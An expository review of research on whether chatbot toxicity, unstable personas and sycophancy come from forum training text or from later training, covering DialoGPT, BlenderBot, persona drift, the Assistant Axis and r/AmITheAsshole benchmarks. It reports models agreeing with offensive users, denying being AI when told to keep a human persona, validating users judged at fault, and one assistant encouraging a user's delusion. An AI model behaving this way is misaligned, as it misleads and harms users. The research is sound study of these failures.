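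When Zhang and colleagues built DialoGPT, they tried to prevent hostility by removing threads that contained offensive phrases. The filter changed the model's vocabulary. Baheti and colleagues checked offensive replies against a list of 378 rude words and patterns, and found a match in 66.47% of those by Reddit users, 39.59% of those by GPT-3 and only 3.35% of those by DialoGPT. The other 173 of DialoGPT's 179 offensive replies contained nothing on the list.

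Many insults contain no rude words, and a reply can also be offensive because it agrees with a hostile message. BlenderBot responded to a rant about online dating with "I know right" and added that "they" only wanted to hook up. Annotators marked the reply as offensive, but a word filter would have let it through.

In *#MeToo Alexa*, Cercas Curry and Rieser (2018) tested how chatbots respond to sexual harassment. They wrote 35 prompts based on messages that customers had sent to a chatbot, ranging from questions about its gender to insults and demands for sex. They collected 689 replies from commercial assistants, rule-based bots, bots trained on conversation and bots built for sexual chat. The commercial assistants mostly avoided answering. The bots trained on conversation were mostly incoherent, but some insulted the user back and others seemed to flirt.

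To test whether bias in the training data made chatbots seem to flirt, Cercas Curry and Rieser trained their own model on 20,000 Reddit exchanges that they had filtered for profanity. It was the only system in the study that they described as trained on Reddit, so the results for the other bots are weak evidence about the effect of forum data. Their model also seemed to flirt. When asked about the size of its breasts, it replied, "How about you ask me?" They concluded that the cause was the way people read meaning into replies, not bias in the data.

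They have a point about that reply, which could come from an innocent conversation and sounds flirtatious only after that question. But the experiment can't show that the training data is harmless in general. The researchers did not train the same model on unfiltered Reddit text for comparison, and ToxiChat later showed how much hostility can remain in a model after developers filter out profanity.

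### Changing the text and keeping the model

*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) compared copies of GPT-2 that had been further trained on different text. The researchers took 100,000 sentences from web pages that Reddit users had linked to, cut each sentence in half and had the models continue from the first half. Perspective API, a widely used program, scored the continuations for toxicity from 0 to 1, and the researchers counted 0.5 or more as toxic.

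They made two more versions of GPT-2 by continuing its pretraining, one on non-toxic documents and the other on toxic ones. They also tried a filter that stopped the original model from writing any word on a list of slurs and swear words. The table shows how often each version produced at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts.

| Version of GPT-2 | No opening | Harmless opening | Toxic opening |
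|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 33% | 48% | 88% |
| Original with word filter | 27% | 43% | 81% |
| Further trained on non-toxic text | 9% | 23% | 59% |
| Further trained on toxic text | 93% | 77% | 96% |

This is much stronger evidence than any of the chatbot incidents that training text can make a model toxic. The two further-trained versions started from the same model, and the one trained on toxic text became far more toxic. The prompt also mattered, since even the version trained on non-toxic text produced something toxic for 59% of the toxic openings.

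The percentages are less alarming than they sound, because one toxic continuation in 25 is enough to count. If every continuation carried the same risk, a rate of about 2.6% would produce the 48% in the table. The training text also came from web pages rather than forum replies, so the experiment shows that toxic text makes a model more toxic, but not that forum conversation does. The final round of training used only toxic text, a much higher concentration than in ordinary pretraining. Gehman and colleagues estimated that 4.3% of the documents in GPT-2's original corpus were toxic. Developers would have to vary the amount of toxic text during pretraining itself to learn the effect of a realistic amount, as researchers later did with posts from the forum 4chan.

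Perspective API tends to mistakenly give high toxicity scores to text that merely mentions a minority or uses African American English. A developer who used it to clean a corpus could remove speech by the people the filter was supposed to protect.

### The politer bot agreed more

Baheti and colleagues borrowed two of these methods for DialoGPT. For the first, they continued training it only on replies that their classifiers had labelled safe and neutral. For the second, they trained it on replies preceded by labels for offensiveness and stance, then supplied the "safe" and "neutral" labels when generating responses. Two annotators compared both versions with the original DialoGPT and the first BlenderBot on 250 threads that ended in an offensive comment.

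| Model | Plausible | Offensive | Agreed | Disagreed | Neutral |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DialoGPT | 65.2% | 26.0% | 21.2% | 7.2% | 71.6% |
| BlenderBot | 91.2% | 13.6% | 26.0% | 14.4% | 59.6% |
| DialoGPT, further trained on safe and neutral replies | 77.2% | 18.4% | 17.2% | 8.4% | 74.4% |
| DialoGPT, with labels | 84.0% | 22.8% | 21.6% | 9.2% | 69.2% |

BlenderBot was about half as offensive as DialoGPT, but it agreed with more of the offensive comments. Facebook had fine-tuned BlenderBot on polite conversations in which crowdworkers showed empathy and took an interest in each other. A habit of sympathising with whoever is speaking helps when that person has lost a job, but it can lead a model to agree with someone who has just said that they hate somebody.

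The comparison doesn't establish that politeness was the cause. The difference in agreement is 12 replies out of 250, which could easily be chance. BlenderBot was also about eight times the size of DialoGPT and was trained on different data. It used beam search, which had drastically cut offensive replies in Henderson and colleagues' experiment. Its replies also had a minimum length, which gave them more room to agree or disagree. They were far more coherent too, and a reply that makes no sense can't express agreement or disagreement. That may also be why BlenderBot disagreed twice as often as DialoGPT. The labels were more reliable this time. The two annotators reached 0.74 for stance and 0.76 for offensiveness on Cohen's kappa, a scale similar to Krippendorff's alpha.

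A less-noticed result from the same study avoids most of these problems because it compares two versions of DialoGPT with the same size and architecture. The researchers further trained one version on safe replies, whether or not they were neutral. On 500 offensive threads, their classifiers marked 16.0% of its replies as offensive, down from 29.6% for the original, but the share marked as agreeing rose from 13.8% to 18.4%. When the researchers trained on replies that were both safe and neutral, agreement fell to 9.0% and 18.2% of the replies were offensive. The classifiers underestimated agreement, so the exact figures are doubtful, but the pattern suggests that removing rude replies from the training data doesn't stop a model from agreeing with rude people. Developers have to address this agreement separately, and it is closely related to the sycophancy of current assistants.

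Staying neutral also has a drawback. When two Reddit users were insulting someone called Blake, the version trained on safe and neutral replies answered, "A true epic underdog story." The annotators rated this neutral, and it is inoffensive, but a person who answered like that would seem not to have been listening.

### Are current assistants hostile?

DialoGPT and the first BlenderBot are older models that had far less post-training than today's assistants. When researchers put current assistants into forum conversations, the assistants are usually more civil than the people there. In *AI-human hybrid conversations*, Chakraborty, You and Banerjee (2026) had AI agents continue real Reddit discussions about entertainment, gaming, technology and relationships. The agents were more positive and much less toxic than the Reddit users, even when given personas based on real members of those communities.

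AI assistants' civility probably comes more from post-training than from better pretraining data. In *Computational Turing Test Reveals Systematic Differences Between Human and AI Language*, Pagan, Törnberg and colleagues (2025) asked nine open models to imitate replies from X, Bluesky and Reddit. A classifier could tell the imitations from real replies at least 85% of the time in the main test, and toxicity scores were among the most useful clues on all three platforms. Some of the base models were the hardest to tell from people, while models trained to follow instructions were easier to detect. This suggests that the base model retains the forum's way of speaking and that post-training makes it less likely to appear.

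Models that are rarely hostile by default can become hostile depending on what is in the prompt. *Generative Exaggeration in LLM Social Agents* (2025) reports that about 5% of human replies in its social-media data were toxic, and that models produced few toxic replies when they had no information about the user they were imitating. When the researchers supplied a user's past tweets, Gemini models often became more toxic than the humans, and tended to imitate the worst tweets in the sample instead of the typical ones. *Characterising Toxicity in Generative Large Language Models* (2026) found a similar effect with toxic prompts. Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 responded to these with toxic text with a probability above 98%, though versions with further fine-tuning produced less of it. Both are small open models, so an assistant with a company's full safety training may behave differently.

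The best-publicised recent example shows that ChatGPT can write escalating insults in a long hostile context, but not that it would insult its own user. Tantucci and Culpeper (2026), in *Can ChatGPT reciprocate impoliteness?*, gave ChatGPT the transcripts of five real arguments about parking, one turn at a time. It was less impolite overall than the people had been, but it used sarcasm and other indirect insults in 27% of its turns, compared with 9% for the humans. It also became ruder as the arguments went on, and at one point threatened to scratch somebody's car with a key. However, the researchers had asked it for "the most plausible response" by a particular speaker, so it was predicting what an angry driver would say next. OpenAI told Euronews (2026) that the model was GPT-4o, which is no longer available.

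Moltbook, a social network on which AI agents write all the posts, provides evidence of how models talk to each other. *Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) found that words expressing anger were over 75% rarer there than on Reddit. *Form Without Function* (2026) classed 27.6% of the site's content as toxic, manipulative or malicious. Both findings can hold, because scams and manipulation can be friendly in tone. Ten accounts produced a fifth of the harmful material, so much of it may reflect how a few people set up their agents rather than how models usually behave.

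People are seldom hostile to an assistant in private chats, so these chats give it little hostility to copy. *How User-AI Mistreatment Occurs and Matters in Conversational Systems?* (Zeng, Hasan and He, 2026) analysed 777,453 English conversations from 2023 and estimated that users mistreated the model in 0.90% of their messages, including attempts to pressure it into breaking its rules. Most of the conversations came from a site where people test and compare models, so the rate in ordinary use could be quite different.

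In July 2026, Guey, Zhang and colleagues gave eight assistants ordinary tasks, such as fixing code, and became more insulting over five turns (*How AI Assistants Respond to Repeated Abuse*, 2026). By the last turn, Gemini 3.1 Pro had ended the conversation in 24 of 48 cases and GPT-5.6 Sol in 15. Claude Fable 5 never ended the conversation, but it usually stopped working, objected to the insults and offered to continue later. Grok 4.5 carried on with the task in 44 of 48 cases.

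The researchers did not record whether any assistant insulted the user back, so the results don't show how often assistants retaliated. The abuse was also aimed at the assistant, whereas ToxiChat tested whether a model would side with someone who was insulting a third person. None of these newer studies repeats that test.

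## Why do models trained on many speakers have trouble keeping one identity?

A Reddit thread about moving house might contain replies from forty people in forty towns. A model that learns to predict those replies has to give some probability to every town, because any of those people could have written the next post. Nothing in that training requires the model to answer as the same speaker every time, which is what chatbot users expect.

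### A mixture of speakers

If s stands for a speaker, the probability of a reply in such a corpus is

P(reply | context) = Σₛ P(s | context) × P(reply | s, context).

The probability of a reply is a sum over possible speakers. Each term multiplies the chance that a speaker writes next, given the text so far, by the chance that this speaker writes that particular reply. The model learns only the total, but to predict the corpus well it has to behave as if it first drew a speaker and then drew a reply from that speaker. If it draws a new speaker for the next reply, the two replies can come from different people.

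Suppose that 50% of the speakers live in London, 30% in Leeds and 20% in Cardiff. Somebody asks the model where it lives, then asks again when the first answer is no longer in view. The chance that the answers match is

0.5² + 0.3² + 0.2² = 0.25 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.38.

Two of the model's answers contradict each other 62% of the time, even though each is a good prediction of what somebody would say. Five answers would all agree only about 3% of the time.

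Text in the model's context changes the first factor, P(s | context). Suppose a profile reading "I live in Leeds" raises the probability of Leeds to 90% and leaves 5% for each of the other two cities. Two separate answers then match with probability 0.81 + 0.0025 + 0.0025, or about 0.82. Having the earlier answer in the context can also make a match more likely. If the model repeats that answer nine times in ten and otherwise draws again, the probability of a match is 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.38, or about 0.94.

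Random choice is only part of the problem. A model that always chose the most likely answer would give the answer London every time it was asked "Where do you live?", but rewording the question can change which answer is most likely. In Scotland, "Where do you stay?" often means "Where do you live?", so the most likely answer to that wording may well be Glasgow.

### Contradictions in early chatbots

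*A Neural Conversational Model* (Vinyals and Le, 2015) describes a Google model trained on 62 million sentences of film subtitles. It gave its name as Julia and its birth date as July 20, 1977. It answered that it was a lawyer when asked about its job, but a doctor when asked what it did. The subtitles did not mark who was speaking, and the researchers trained the model to predict each sentence from only the one before, so it was not trained to stay consistent with its earlier answers. Vinyals and Le attributed the inconsistency to the simplicity of the model and the dataset. This failure isn't limited to models trained on forums, since films have many speakers too.

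In *A Persona-Based Neural Conversation Model*, Li, Galley and colleagues (2016) found that a model trained on 25 million snippets of Twitter conversation gave contradictory answers about itself. It said it lived in Los Angeles, then in Madrid, then in England, and it gave its age as both 16 and 18. The researchers describe such models as choosing the most likely reply, which is in effect a consensus of everybody in the data. The most likely answers to different questions may come from different people, so together they may not fit any one person.

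Their remedy was to give the model the speaker's identity. They assigned each of 74,003 Twitter users a vector, a list of numbers that the model learned during training and used to choose every word. In the formula, this replaces the sum over speakers with a single term, P(reply | s, context). Users who write alike get similar vectors, so the model can guess that somebody who sounds British lives in the UK even if nobody asked them where they live.

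To test for consistency, the researchers wrote 24 pairs of related questions, such as which country and which city the speaker lives in. Judges compared the answers of a model with speaker vectors to those of a model without them. Excluding ties, they judged the model with vectors more consistent in 56.7% of cases, not much above the 50% expected by chance. One simulated user lived in Jakarta but came from England, and had studied both business and psychology.

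Fixing the speaker did not remove most of the contradictions, so mixing speakers may not be the only cause. Alternatively, the vectors may have been too vague, since the users averaged only 92 conversational turns each and most people don't often mention facts like their degree on Twitter.

Zhang, Dinan and colleagues (2018) explicitly blamed the data in *Personalizing Dialogue Agents*, writing that training on sources such as Reddit and Twitter produces "a model averaged over many different speakers". "Averaged" is slightly misleading, because when asked where it lives, such a model answers as one speaker or another, saying London or Leeds rather than somewhere in between. Zhang and colleagues described the speaker in plain sentences instead of vectors. Crowdworkers wrote 1,155 profiles, each with at least five sentences such as "I am a vegetarian. I like swimming." Pairs of crowdworkers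 then played these characters while getting to know each other, which produced the PersonaChat dataset of 10,907 conversations.

Other crowdworkers chatted with the resulting models and rated their consistency from 1 to 5. They also saw two profiles and guessed which one belonged to the model, so random guessing would score 50% on average.

| Speaker | Consistency | Correct profile guesses |
|---|---|---|
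| Model trained on Twitter | 1.95 | 57% |
| PersonaChat model that writes replies, no profile | 2.98 | 51% |
| The same kind of model, with a profile | 3.14 | 72% |
| PersonaChat model that picks stored replies, no profile | 3.36 | 59% |
| The same kind of model, with a profile | 3.44 | 81% |
| Human | 4.36 | 95% |

The profiles made the models much easier to recognise but barely more consistent. With 100 conversations per model and widely scattered ratings, gains of 0.16 and 0.08 could easily be chance. The PersonaChat models outscored the Twitter model by far more than that, even without a profile, although they had also learned from thousands of conversations between different people. Each speaker in PersonaChat had kept to one character and answered questions about it, and the models may have learned to be consistent from that. The comparison also favoured them because the raters tested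 every model in the kind of conversation found in PersonaChat.

### Taking on the partner's identity

Early chatbots also confused themselves with the person they were talking to. Shuster, Urbanek and colleagues (2021), in *Am I Me or You?*, measured how often this happened in BlenderBot, Facebook's Reddit-trained chatbot, after fine-tuning it on conversations from a fantasy role-playing game. The model received its character's name and description, its partner's name and a description of the place. In one chat it played a kitchen helper and asked a hunter for some meat. When the hunter named a price, the model replied that it was "just a poor hunter trying to make a living". At the point where it wrote "hunter", it gave that word a probability of 0.39 and "helper" 0.12.

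Crowdworkers who talked to the model marked a mistaken identity in 6.45% of its utterances, compared with 1.34% for human players. The model made the mistake at least once in 35% of conversations.

Forgetting doesn't explain these identity mistakes very well. BlenderBot could read only the last 128 tokens, so the description of its character might be cut off. But when the researchers extended this to 1,024 tokens, enough to hold everything, the rate of mistaken identity rose slightly, to 7.35%. The model also had the information it needed to tell characters apart. After the researchers trained it to identify which of 427 characters was speaking, it was right 87% of the time on test conversations, but it still mistook its own identity in 10% of its utterances.

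Two changes did help. One made the model reread the character information before choosing each word, which lowered the rate to 4–5%. The other had a separate classifier choose the draft reply that best fitted the character. Together they reduced mistakes to 2.23% of utterances and 14.7% of conversations. The rate per conversation was still about three times the human rate.

In the formula's terms, the model had put too much weight on the wrong speaker, one already in the conversation. Reddit data may also encourage this mistake, because many people who reply to "I'm a software engineer" are software engineers themselves and say so. Shuster and colleagues did not test that explanation. They relate the mistake to more general weaknesses of language models, such as repetition and a poor grasp of word order.

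### Claims to be human

Even a chatbot that kept perfectly to one speaker from its training text would usually claim to be a person, as "Julia" did, because nearly all the speakers were people. In *Robots-Dont-Cry*, Gros, Li and Yu (2022) asked crowdworkers to judge whether a machine could truthfully say each of about 880 replies from nine sources. A machine could not truthfully say "That movie made me cry," for example.

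The raters considered about 20% of Reddit replies impossible for a machine, along with roughly half of the PersonaChat profile sentences and a third of BlenderBot's replies. They accepted nearly everything in conversations about bookings and similar tasks. The figures are rough because the raters saw only about 100 replies from each source, and fewer than half of the completed surveys passed the quality checks. Still, the profiles that researchers had introduced to make chatbots consistent were the worst source of false claims to be human. A model playing a vegetarian whose father worked for Ford may be consistent even though what it says about itself is false.

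Telling a model that it was an AI did not reliably prevent these claims. When Gros and colleagues gave the largest GPT-3 model a prompt that introduced it as an AI assistant, about 17% of its replies (plausible range 8% to 25%) still made claims that could not be true of a machine. The researchers had chosen messages that tended to draw such replies, so the rate in ordinary conversation was probably lower. Models with about a billion parameters did no worse than models with about 175 billion.

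More recent assistants will also claim to be human if instructed to. *Love, Lies, and Language Models* (2025) describes a test in which researchers told GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 3.7 to keep up a human persona, then asked them in five ways whether they were AI. None admitted it in 300 attempts. This is a serious problem for people targeted by chatbot scams, but it is weak evidence about training text, because the models were following instructions.

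### Instructions that fade

Developers now usually assign a persona through a system prompt, a set of instructions placed before the conversation. In *Measuring and Controlling Instruction (In)Stability in Language Model Dialogs*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) measured how long models keep following such instructions. They had two copies of LLaMA2-chat-70B, an open assistant model from Meta, talk to each other for eight rounds under different system prompts. For example, one copy might be told to always answer joyfully and the other to always answer in French. They then returned to each round, replaced the message to the second copy with a test question, and used a program to score the answer, for example by the probability that it was in French.

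Over 200 conversations, the second copy gradually stopped following its own instruction and began following its partner's. BlenderBot's kitchen helper had become a hunter in much the same way, but this model had already been post-trained as an assistant.

Li and colleagues suspected that the trouble comes from how these models use earlier text. When a transformer, the type of network behind most language models, produces a token, it gives each earlier token a weight, called attention, and the weights add up to 1. The researchers measured the total share of attention that went to the system prompt in a smaller LLaMA model. That share stayed almost level while the model was writing a reply, but dropped sharply after each message from the other speaker. If attention had spread evenly over the growing text, the share would have declined within replies too.

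They then raised π, the system prompt's share of attention, by replacing it with πᵏ, where k is between 0 and 1, and scaling down the attention to everything else. For example, if π is 0.04 and k is 0.5, the share rises to 0.2. The model followed its instructions for longer, but its score on MMLU, a test of knowledge in many subjects, fell. Repeating the system prompt before the user's messages worked better late in the conversation, but took up much of the model's context window.

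This supports fading attention as one cause of the drift but doesn't prove it, because increasing a model's attention to its instructions could help even if the drift had another cause. *Prompting Against Persona Drift* (2026) mentions two other possibilities. The model may be unable to suppress text that competes with its instructions, and preference training may add to the problem by rewarding socially desirable replies.

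### The default persona and what moves it

An assistant also has a persona when nobody assigns it one. In *The Assistant Axis*, Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) looked for this persona inside three open models, Gemma 2 27B, Qwen 3 32B and Llama 3.3 70B. They told each model to play 275 roles, from reviewer to ghost, and asked it 240 questions in each role, such as how it viewed people who take credit for others' work. For each role, they averaged the model's activations (the numbers it computes internally as it writes) over the replies that were in character. They did the same for replies the model gave as itself.

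The researchers then looked for the direction in which the roles differed most, and found nearly the same one in all three models. Bards, ghosts and other fantastical characters lay towards one end, and consultants, reviewers and evaluators towards the other. The default persona lay almost at the consultants' extreme. They defined the Assistant Axis as

v = average activation of the default persona − average activation of the roles.

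The researchers tested the axis's effect by steering, which means adding or subtracting a direction while the model runs. When they told Qwen to act as a debugger and asked its name, it normally answered that it was Qwen, a language model. When they steered it away from the assistant end, it said it was Alex Carter, a software developer with over a decade of experience. A modern assistant can therefore still produce the kind of human biography that early chatbots gave, though post-training has made this less likely.

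The axis seems to come partly from pretraining. Lu and colleagues extracted it from finished assistants and used it to steer the base versions of Gemma 2 and Llama 3.1. When steered towards the assistant end, the models more often completed "My job is to" as therapists or consultants, and less often as people with a religious purpose. This fits the persona selection model, the idea that post-training selects a character the model already learned in pretraining.

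Next, the researchers had other AI models play users in conversations of up to 15 turns, with 100 conversations on each of four subjects. Help with coding and writing kept all three models near the assistant end of the axis. Conversations about users' emotional problems or whether AI is conscious moved them well away from that end. Similarly, Bing chat had become erratic in 2023 when Kevin Roose asked about its "shadow self".

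The user's latest message accounted for 53% to 77% of the variation in where the next reply fell on the axis, but only 10% of the variation in how far that reply had moved from the previous one. So the default persona seems to depend mostly on what the user has just written, rather than wearing away steadily as a conversation gets longer. A practical request tends to bring it back. However, what a user writes also depends on how the conversation has gone.

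Leaving the assistant end isn't harmful in itself. Telling Qwen to play an angel or a demon moved it about equally far, but it answered more harmful requests as the demon. Replies near the assistant end were very rarely harmful. To keep models there, the researchers developed activation capping, which changes an activation h as follows:

h ← h − v × min(⟨h, v⟩ − τ, 0).

Here ⟨h, v⟩ is the activation's position on the axis, with v scaled to length 1, and τ is the lowest position allowed. If τ is 10 and the position is 6, the formula adds 4 units of v to bring the position up to 10. If the position is 12, nothing changes. The researchers set τ close to the default persona's average position and applied the cap to 8 of Qwen's 64 layers and 16 of Llama's 80.

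Capping cut harmful replies by nearly 60% on prompts that assign the model a character to get past its safety training. The models did about as well as before on four tests of instruction following, knowledge, mathematics and emotional intelligence. The researchers chose the layers and the cap based on results from these same tests, so the benefit on new prompts may be smaller.

The evidence that capping prevents drift in ordinary conversation is much weaker, since it comes from a few replayed conversations. In one, a user who believed they were discovering a new form of AI consciousness said their family was worried about them. Without capping, Qwen answered, "You're touching the edges of something real." With capping, it responded cautiously and did not encourage the belief. In two others, users were withdrawing from everyone they knew. The original models supported the withdrawal, while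 the capped models suggested talking to other people. The users were simulated, and none of the three models was among the most capable available.

Work with real conversations suggests that the manner of commercial assistants shifts too. In *ContextEcho*, Ding, Yu and colleagues (2026) copied a 1,242-turn coding session at twelve points and used the copies to ask 23 models unrelated questions. An assistant that says in a new chat that it has no preferences might, partway through the session, name Python as its favourite programming language. On a scale from 0 to 3 for how assistant-like their answers were, 17 of the models scored at least 0.30 points lower with the session as context than with meaningless text of the same length.

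The shift was often present at the first point measured and did not grow steadily, so gradual forgetting is an unlikely explanation. Unrelated sessions had a similar effect, so the content of the history mattered little. The shift seems to contradict the finding that coding keeps models in character, but Lu and colleagues measured activations in short simulated chats, while Ding and colleagues judged wording in long sessions. Having a favourite programming language is also a much smaller change than becoming Alex Carter. *ContextEcho* treats drift as a change of register and does not assume that the model's identity has changed. A single short reminder restored the model's usual manner, though results from control reminders suggested that almost any interruption might do the same.

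### Is today's drift the same problem?

The mixture formula can describe both the old contradictions and the new drift. In the 2015 film model, probability was spread over many speakers from the first question. Post-training moves most of it to one character, and a conversation about grief or consciousness moves some of it away again. *Attractor States Emerge in Multi-Turn LLM Conversations* (2026) discusses a similar argument that the assistant is an underspecified fictional character, which the model fills in with patterns from pretraining and post-training.

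But the formula would fit almost any behaviour, because nobody observes which speaker a model is "drawing". It would be more useful to test whether a greater variety of speakers in the training text makes a model less stable. The human biographies and the results from base models are some evidence that it does, since they suggest that pretraining supplied both the assistant's character and the alternatives to it.

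The film model had little information about who it was supposed to be. BlenderBot and LLaMA2-chat had a different problem, because they were given that information but failed to use it. A model trained on only one person's letters might lose track of its instructions too. Qwen's reply to the worried user could also be sycophancy, and Lu and colleagues describe it as reinforcing the user's beliefs.

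The axis can't answer the question, because moving along it doesn't necessarily mean taking on another identity. *Many Are My Names* (2026) builds a similar direction but uses it only for measurement. Its results suggest that models distinguish the assistant from a role partly with the same internal features that distinguish the assistant from a story. A model far from the assistant end may therefore have started writing fiction.

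A direct test would train one model on text by many speakers and another on the same amount of text by a few, give both the same post-training, and compare how far they drift. The 2016 Twitter experiment came closest. It compared models with and without speaker labels and found that the labels improved consistency only slightly, but it used a much older kind of network that was not post-trained as an assistant. The studies of drift in modern assistants compared finished models and did not vary their training text.

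## Does sycophancy come from the source text or from later training?

People on forums often agree with each other, so a model could have learned sycophancy by imitating them. The main rival explanation is post-training, when developers reward replies that people like, including replies that tell them they are right.

Several groups tested open models in 2026 to see whether sycophancy comes from the source text or from later training, and the answer depends on which kind of sycophancy they measured. If it comes from the source text, base models should already show it, and a finished assistant should flatter people about as much as the writers it learned from did. If it comes from later training, base models should show little of it, and it should increase during that training.

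### Do base models agree with users?

The best-known evidence that sycophancy comes from the source text is in *Discovering Language Model Behaviors with Model-Written Evaluations* (2022), by Perez and colleagues at Anthropic. They gave models a short biography of a user, followed by a question. In one example, a language researcher called Alice says that recent progress in her field has been remarkable, then asks whether most recent research is on the wrong track. "Disagree" counts as the sycophantic answer because it matches Alice's view. Larger models matched the user's view much more often than smaller ones, and the amount of preference training made little difference. Even models with no preference training strongly favoured the user's view.

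The blogger nostalgebraist (2023) found this startling, because nothing in the prompt tells a base model that the assistant shares the user's opinions. For *openai api base models are not sycophantic at any size*, the blogger ran one of the same question sets on OpenAI's base models. On average, davinci gave the user's view a probability of 53.7%, and the newer davinci-002 gave it 53.5%, where 50% would mean no preference. A commenter with access to the GPT-4 base model reported 56.7%. Two models that OpenAI had trained further, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, were clearly sycophantic.

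In a comment on the post, Perez asked whether the results differed because the two tests measured different things. But neither switching to Anthropic's measure nor matching the end of Anthropic's prompt changed the results much. Another commenter guessed that sycophancy depends on the training text and the prompt, since people on some websites mostly agree and people on others mostly argue.

That guess looks more plausible now. In *Don't Blame The Preferences*, Yang, Zehr and colleagues (2026) ran three of Anthropic's question sets on the base versions of SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Llama 3.1, and all three models sided with the user 71% to 72% of the time. These models are much newer than davinci, and their training text may include chatbot conversations that people have posted online. Some developers also now add example instructions and replies late in pretraining. Either could teach a base model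 that assistants agree with people, but nobody has tested whether this explains the gap. Yang and colleagues also scored the models differently, using a program to judge written answers and discarding the unclear ones.

Yao, Parihar and colleagues (2026), in *Locating Sycophancy Across Training Stages in Open Language Models*, explain more of the disagreement. They tested 13 versions of models from five families on multiple-choice questions, adding a sentence such as "I think the answer is B" when B was wrong. They measured the model's lead, meaning how strongly it favours its own answer over B, in log-odds. The effect of the suggestion is

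push = lead without the suggestion − lead with the suggestion.

The model can switch to B only if the push is at least as large as the original lead. If a base model has a lead of 1 and the finished assistant has a lead of 3 (odds of about 20 to 1), a push of 2 changes the base model's answer but not the assistant's, even though both gave the suggestion the same weight. Post-training increases these leads, so counting changed answers can make an assistant look less sycophantic than its base model when it is only more confident.

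Yao and colleagues found that every base model moved toward the suggested answer, and moved further if the suggestion came from a professor than from a stranger who was usually wrong. They made ten such comparisons on each of four datasets for five pairs of models, each pair consisting of a base model and the finished assistant. The direction was the same for both models in 196 of the 200 cases.

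But much of this effect isn't deference, because the sentence "One of the listed options is B", which makes no claim about the answer, had between half and all of the effect of the professor's statement. A base model is also right to treat a claim in the text as a clue to what comes next, because people who name an answer are often correct. This kind of sycophancy seems to come from pretraining, but a model could learn it from textbooks as easily as from forums.

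The results were quite different when the model had already answered correctly and the user replied, "Are you sure? I don't think that's right." The three base models that Yao and colleagues could measure mostly kept their answers. The released assistants gave up more than half of the answers they had held loosely, and between 6% and 52% of those they had held most firmly. The assistants already gave in this way after supervised fine-tuning. Preference training then reduced the tendency in the Tülu 3 family and increased it in OLMo 2.

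*The Development of Sycophancy in Language Models* (Huang and Cai, 2026) reports that sycophancy usually appears before later training. The researchers tested 741 saved versions of 30 models from 10 families, covering early pretraining through release. In each test, a user describes something they did, such as putting peanuts in cookies for a friend with a deadly allergy, and asks whether it was wrong. The researchers wrote the assistant's first verdict, had the user object, and measured how much more often the model changed the verdict after the objection than after a neutral remark.

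In OLMo 3 7B, objections raised the chance of a changed answer by 24 percentage points at the end of the main pretraining stage. This effect rose to 59 points within 2,000 steps of midtraining, just as instruction data was added. In Apertus 8B, the effect stayed small until supervised fine-tuning, while in K2-Horizon 3.7B it was present from the earliest testable version. Across 29 of the models, later training changed the effect by a median of 11 points, increasing it in some and reducing it in others.

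The two studies don't necessarily conflict. A model may be less likely to keep a verdict that somebody else wrote for it, and at the end of its main pretraining stage, OLMo 3 changed such verdicts 46% of the time after a neutral remark. Huang and Cai also asked moral questions, while Yao and colleagues counted only questions that the model had answered correctly. The OLMo 3 result shows that finding sycophancy in a base model is weak evidence that forum text caused it, because a modern base model may have been trained on many examples of an assistant obeying a user.

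Post-training also affects which questions a model gives in on under pressure. Huang and Cai used other models to predict where the released Tülu 3 8B would give in. After they accounted for changes that happened without pressure, predictions based on the version from its own preference-training stage removed 85% of the remaining error, compared with 19% for predictions based on a different assistant built on the same base. So two assistants can have the same pretraining and similar average scores but give in on different questions.

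### Gentler than the forum

On the subreddit r/AmITheAsshole, people describe a conflict and ask whether they were in the wrong. Readers often tell them bluntly that they were. This makes the forum useful for comparing an assistant with its source text, because researchers can check whether the assistant comforts posters whom the community judged to be in the wrong.

Cheng and colleagues used these posts in a benchmark called *ELEPHANT* (2025). They borrowed the sociologist Erving Goffman's idea of "face", the image of themselves that people want others to accept. They define social sycophancy as protecting the user's face too much, either by affirming what the user did or by avoiding criticism that the situation calls for. Eight models did this much more than people did.

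Yang and colleagues repeated the test at each stage of training, using 2,000 posts that the forum had judged "You're the Asshole". GPT-4o judged whether each reply emotionally validated the poster. The table shows the percentage of coherent model replies that did. Among human replies, the figure was 6.7%.

| Model | Base | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference training | Released |
|---|---|---|---|---|
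| SmolLM3 3B | 14.4% | 62.0% | 52.1% | 52.7% |
| OLMo 3 7B | 19.6% | 73.9% | 87.5% | 82.5% |
| Tülu 3 8B | 18.0% | 58.9% | 51.1% | 52.7% |

People answering such posts validated about 7% of the posters, while the assistants validated between 53% and 83%. The base models were much closer to the human figure, and the largest increase came with supervised fine-tuning. This is strong evidence that the assistants' gentleness did not come from imitating the forum.

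Some form of copying is still possible. A large corpus contains both posts from r/AmITheAsshole, where readers come to judge people, and posts from bereavement forums, where users come to comfort them. Supervised fine-tuning may lead a model to use the comforting voice everywhere. The words would then come from the source text, but the tendency to use them with somebody who needs to apologise would come from later training.

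The base-model figures are also less certain than they look, because only 15% to 45% of the base models' replies to these posts were coherent enough to count. Without that filter, the base models validated the poster 5% to 10% of the time, but that rate includes garbled replies, which are unlikely to validate anyone.

Validation isn't always a fault either, since a friend can say "I can see why you were upset" and then explain why you should apologise. Yang and colleagues therefore also asked the models to give only a verdict. The released versions sided with the poster against the forum on 66% of posts for SmolLM3, 90% for OLMo 3 and 99% for Tülu 3. The researchers also used 1,591 conflicts told once by each party, and Tülu 3 told both parties that they were not at fault in 99.7% of them.

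A model that answered "not at fault" to every post would score 100% without paying any attention to the user, so that result is not necessarily a sign of extreme flattery. OLMo 3's base version came close to this, clearing 99.7% of the posters whom the forum had blamed, while SmolLM3's cleared 0.2%. The verdicts show that the released assistants judge these conflicts poorly, but they are weak evidence of which stage of training caused the problem.

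### What raters reward

The case for later training starts with the people who compare replies. Developers usually use these people's choices to train a preference model, a program that gives each reply a score r so that

P(A preferred to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(r(B) − r(A))).

If raters favour agreement, the preference model gives agreement a higher score, and reinforcement learning then teaches the assistant to agree.

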